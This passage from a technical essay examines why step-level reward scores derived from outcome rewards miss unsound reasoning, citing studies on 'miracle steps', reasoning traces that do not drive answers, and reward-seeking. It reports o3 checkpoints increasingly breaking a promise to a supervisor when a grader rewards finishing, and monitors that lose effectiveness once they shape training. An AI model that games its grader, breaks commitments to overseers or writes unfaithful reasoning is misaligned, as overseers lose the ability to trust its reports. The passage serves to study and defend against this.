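For a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 1, the exact update multiplies each step's probability by 1 − *Q* + *Q*e, where *Q* is the share of traces that end correctly, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows the results of one update and of ten consecutive updates with the success rates held fixed. The log-ratios compare each new policy with the starting one.

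| Step | Start | After one update | Log-ratio | After ten updates | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation (sound) | 50% | 56% | +0.12 | 37% | −0.30 |
| Pattern from three cases (unsound) | 20% | 26% | +0.26 | 63% | +1.15 |
| Algebra slip (unsound) | 30% | 18% | −0.52 | 0.04% | −6.61 |

After one update, the step rule flags the slip but gives the unsupported generalization the highest score of the three. After ten, it also flags the sound derivation. The log-ratio detects only the error that training taught the policy to avoid, so it misses the unsupported generalization, which training taught the policy to make. Accuracy rises from 56% to 83% over the ten updates, so the grader's results would not reveal the problem.

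A perfect critic or probe would miss the error too, because an accurate value estimate rises at the step where the policy generalizes from three cases. The chance of success is 0.56 before that step and 0.90 after it.

Random grading mistakes do much less harm. If the program gave the opposite verdict on a random 20% of traces, the three success rates would become 62%, 74% and 26%, which are closer together but in the same order. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors from errors tied to a feature that the policy can learn to produce. In one study it covers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH problems although the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. In another, the grader wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%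 instead of 85.6%. A lucky step is more like the second kind of error, because the policy can learn to repeat it.

### Whether outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

The example assumes that an unsound step succeeds more often than a sound one. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the opposite is normal. Write *p* for the share of traces with sound reasoning, *S* for the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, *U* for the chance after unsound reasoning, and σ for the standard deviation of the reward. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

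$$\frac{(1-p)(S-U)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for sound traces}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(S-U)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for unsound ones}.$$

Sound reasoning gains probability on average whenever *S* exceeds *U*. At the start of the example, *S* is 0.70 and *U*, averaged over the two unsound steps, is 0.42. The average advantage is +0.28 for sound reasoning and −0.28 for unsound reasoning. But the pattern step alone has an advantage of +0.68, so a rewarded error can gain probability even while unsound reasoning as a whole loses it.

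Wen and colleagues expect *U* to fall as training proceeds. In the example it rises, because training removes the slips first and the remaining unsound traces are mostly ones that get rewarded. The share of sound reasoning rises from 50% to 59% over the first two updates. By then *U* is 0.71, just above *S*, and the share starts to fall. The success rates in the example are invented to show that this can happen. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when a base model's biases happen to produce right answers.

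Their experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has a right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be sound. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

For instance, if three of four attempts have right answers but only one of those is sound, Pass@2 is 100% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

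Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Pass@K, the base model caught up as *K* grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *K* up to 1,024. Its advantage was much less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each reasoning trace several times, and the pattern on AIME was the same whether Wen and colleagues required one favorable verdict, a majority or all of them.

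They also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues saw no such improvement in the run described earlier. Outcome rewards probably favor sound reasoning in many settings, but in both runs training still rewarded many unsound traces.

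### Right answers from invalid steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators study such traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outcome rewards. The table shows the six kinds of flaw they identified. The last column is an inference about what an accurate value estimate would usually do at the flawed step.

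| Flaw | Example | Count | Likely change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 | Small |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 | Rise |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and concludes "for all *n*" | 21 | Rise |
| "Miracle step" | Writes *x* = 1003 after some confused lines | 21 | Rise |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 | Rise |
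| Harmless error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 | Small |

None of these flaws would reliably produce the sharp fall that value-based rules use to detect errors. Miracle steps are the clearest case, since the policy may already be able to recall the answer, which would keep its chance of success high however badly the derivation goes. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other flaws. They suspect that the model memorized many answers before reinforcement learning, but the evidence is a correlation.

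Larger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it answered correctly. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates aren't estimates for ordinary use or current models, because the questions were selected for being prone to the problem and the models date from 2025.

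The annotated traces don't show whether training made flawed reasoning more common. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) compares results before and after outcome training for questions that combine text and images. Accuracy rose on five benchmarks, but the share of answers that were both right and supported by the reasoning didn't change. The gain came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which became much more frequent.

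Rewarding individual steps does not necessarily make a model's reasoning valid. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) rewarded a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for matching the intermediate results of reference solutions. The model reached 63.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards alone. But of 45 sampled traces, 25 were valid before training, 18 after training on outcome rewards, and only about 10 after training on step rewards. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward produced 27 valid traces. With only 45 questions, the drop from 25 to 18 could be chance, but the drop to 10 is less likely to be. The step reward was based on matching numbers, and the model trained on it produced long traces that often contradicted themselves.

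Developers can reduce lucky answers to multiple-choice questions by adding options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the chance of a right choice after flawed reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and systematic preference. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Extra options help less if they are easy to rule out, because flawed reasoning can still lead to the right answer.

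### Policies that side with the grader

In all these cases, the policy could have learned the error without any notion of a grader. A policy may also learn to aim for the grader's approval directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a well-aligned one.

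To tell them apart, the Apollo Research and OpenAI team fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The more the copies' behavior differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

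They applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish without it. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if they said it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

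Other models may not follow this pattern. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in training might explain this. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a quantitative framework for the training pressures that make traits more common, which could help test such arguments. None of this work explains the Olmo result, so an overseer would have to measure the tendency in each policy instead of assuming it.

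None of these experiments measured the values of reasoning steps, but in a reward-seeking policy, an internal estimate of success might be an estimate of approval. The two differ exactly when the grader is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs a second opinion. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this. One copy of the policy would learn that its grader ignores gaps in proofs, and another would learn that its grader penalizes them. If a probe then gave the same incomplete proof a higher score in the first copy, the score would be tracking expected approval.

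### Reasoning that is missing from the trace

A score computed over tokens also assumes that the written reasoning helped to produce the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short and making the model answer immediately. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of *T* reasoning tokens. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

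$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR of zero means that the written reasoning made no difference to how likely the answer was.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with outcome rewards. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. A CIR below 0.1 doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, since a trace that raised the answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 at its very end would score about 0.06. A comparison with models trained to answer directly gives stronger evidence. The models that wrote out reasoning were about 5 points less accurate than the direct-answer models on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, but 18 points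 more accurate where either measure was high.

If the policy's answer is fixed before it writes the first step, value barely changes during the trace. A false step then doesn't affect the outcome, so there is no drop in value to detect, although the step can still mislead a reader. The log-ratio may vary from step to step, but that variation would reflect how training changed the wording rather than how the policy reached the answer.

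The problem varies by task and can be reduced. CIR rose on some mathematical tasks, including advanced geometry. On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 worked traces before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it without lowering accuracy. Some of the gap may remain in much stronger models. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action the grader would reward in 39% to 42%.

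### What a separate scorer avoids

A scorer with its own weights, trained on trusted labels, avoids the central problem. Suppose a trace is labeled a success only if the answer is right and the reasoning is sound. In the earlier example, the derivation still succeeds 70% of the time, but the other two steps never do. With β = 1, the ideal log-ratios become +0.32 for the derivation and −0.47 for each of the others. The step rule now flags the unsupported generalization, and further training of the policy cannot change that score.

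A scorer with separate weights also needs the better labels. Training an implicit PRM on the outcome labels of the same traces would reinforce the same generalization that the policy learned. Most published log-ratio scorers have this problem because their labels still reward correct answers reached by luck.

Mang and colleagues tested how well three separate checkers detect right answers reached by flawed reasoning. An explicit PRM had an F1 of 0.38, and a Qwen model prompted with the list of flaws had 0.55. A model trained to grade each solution against a marking scheme for that problem did best, with 0.69, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were still flawed. When its grades replaced the outcome reward in training, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. The evaluation is partly circular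 because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the marking schemes and counted the flaws, although its judgments agreed well with human annotators'.

Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K are wrong. They also describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. A policy trained for longer may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more likely to look right.

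Hidden states may offer a middle course. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that outcome training improved behavior by changing the policy's output probabilities, without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. If that holds for other kinds of error, a probe trained on human step labels could detect a false step that has a favorable log-ratio. The probe would have its own weights, but its input would come from the policy, so later training could still affect it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that monitors whose verdicts shape a policy's training can stop detecting the behavior they were meant to catch. This could also happen to a monitor that reads internal states.

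Even a separate scorer that shares none of the policy's false beliefs has access only to the text that the reviewer reads. If the policy recalled an answer and then wrote a valid derivation of it, even a perfect scorer could confirm only that the derivation is valid. A valid derivation is enough for someone who wants to rely on the proof, but it is weak evidence about how the policy will handle a question whose answer it can't recall.
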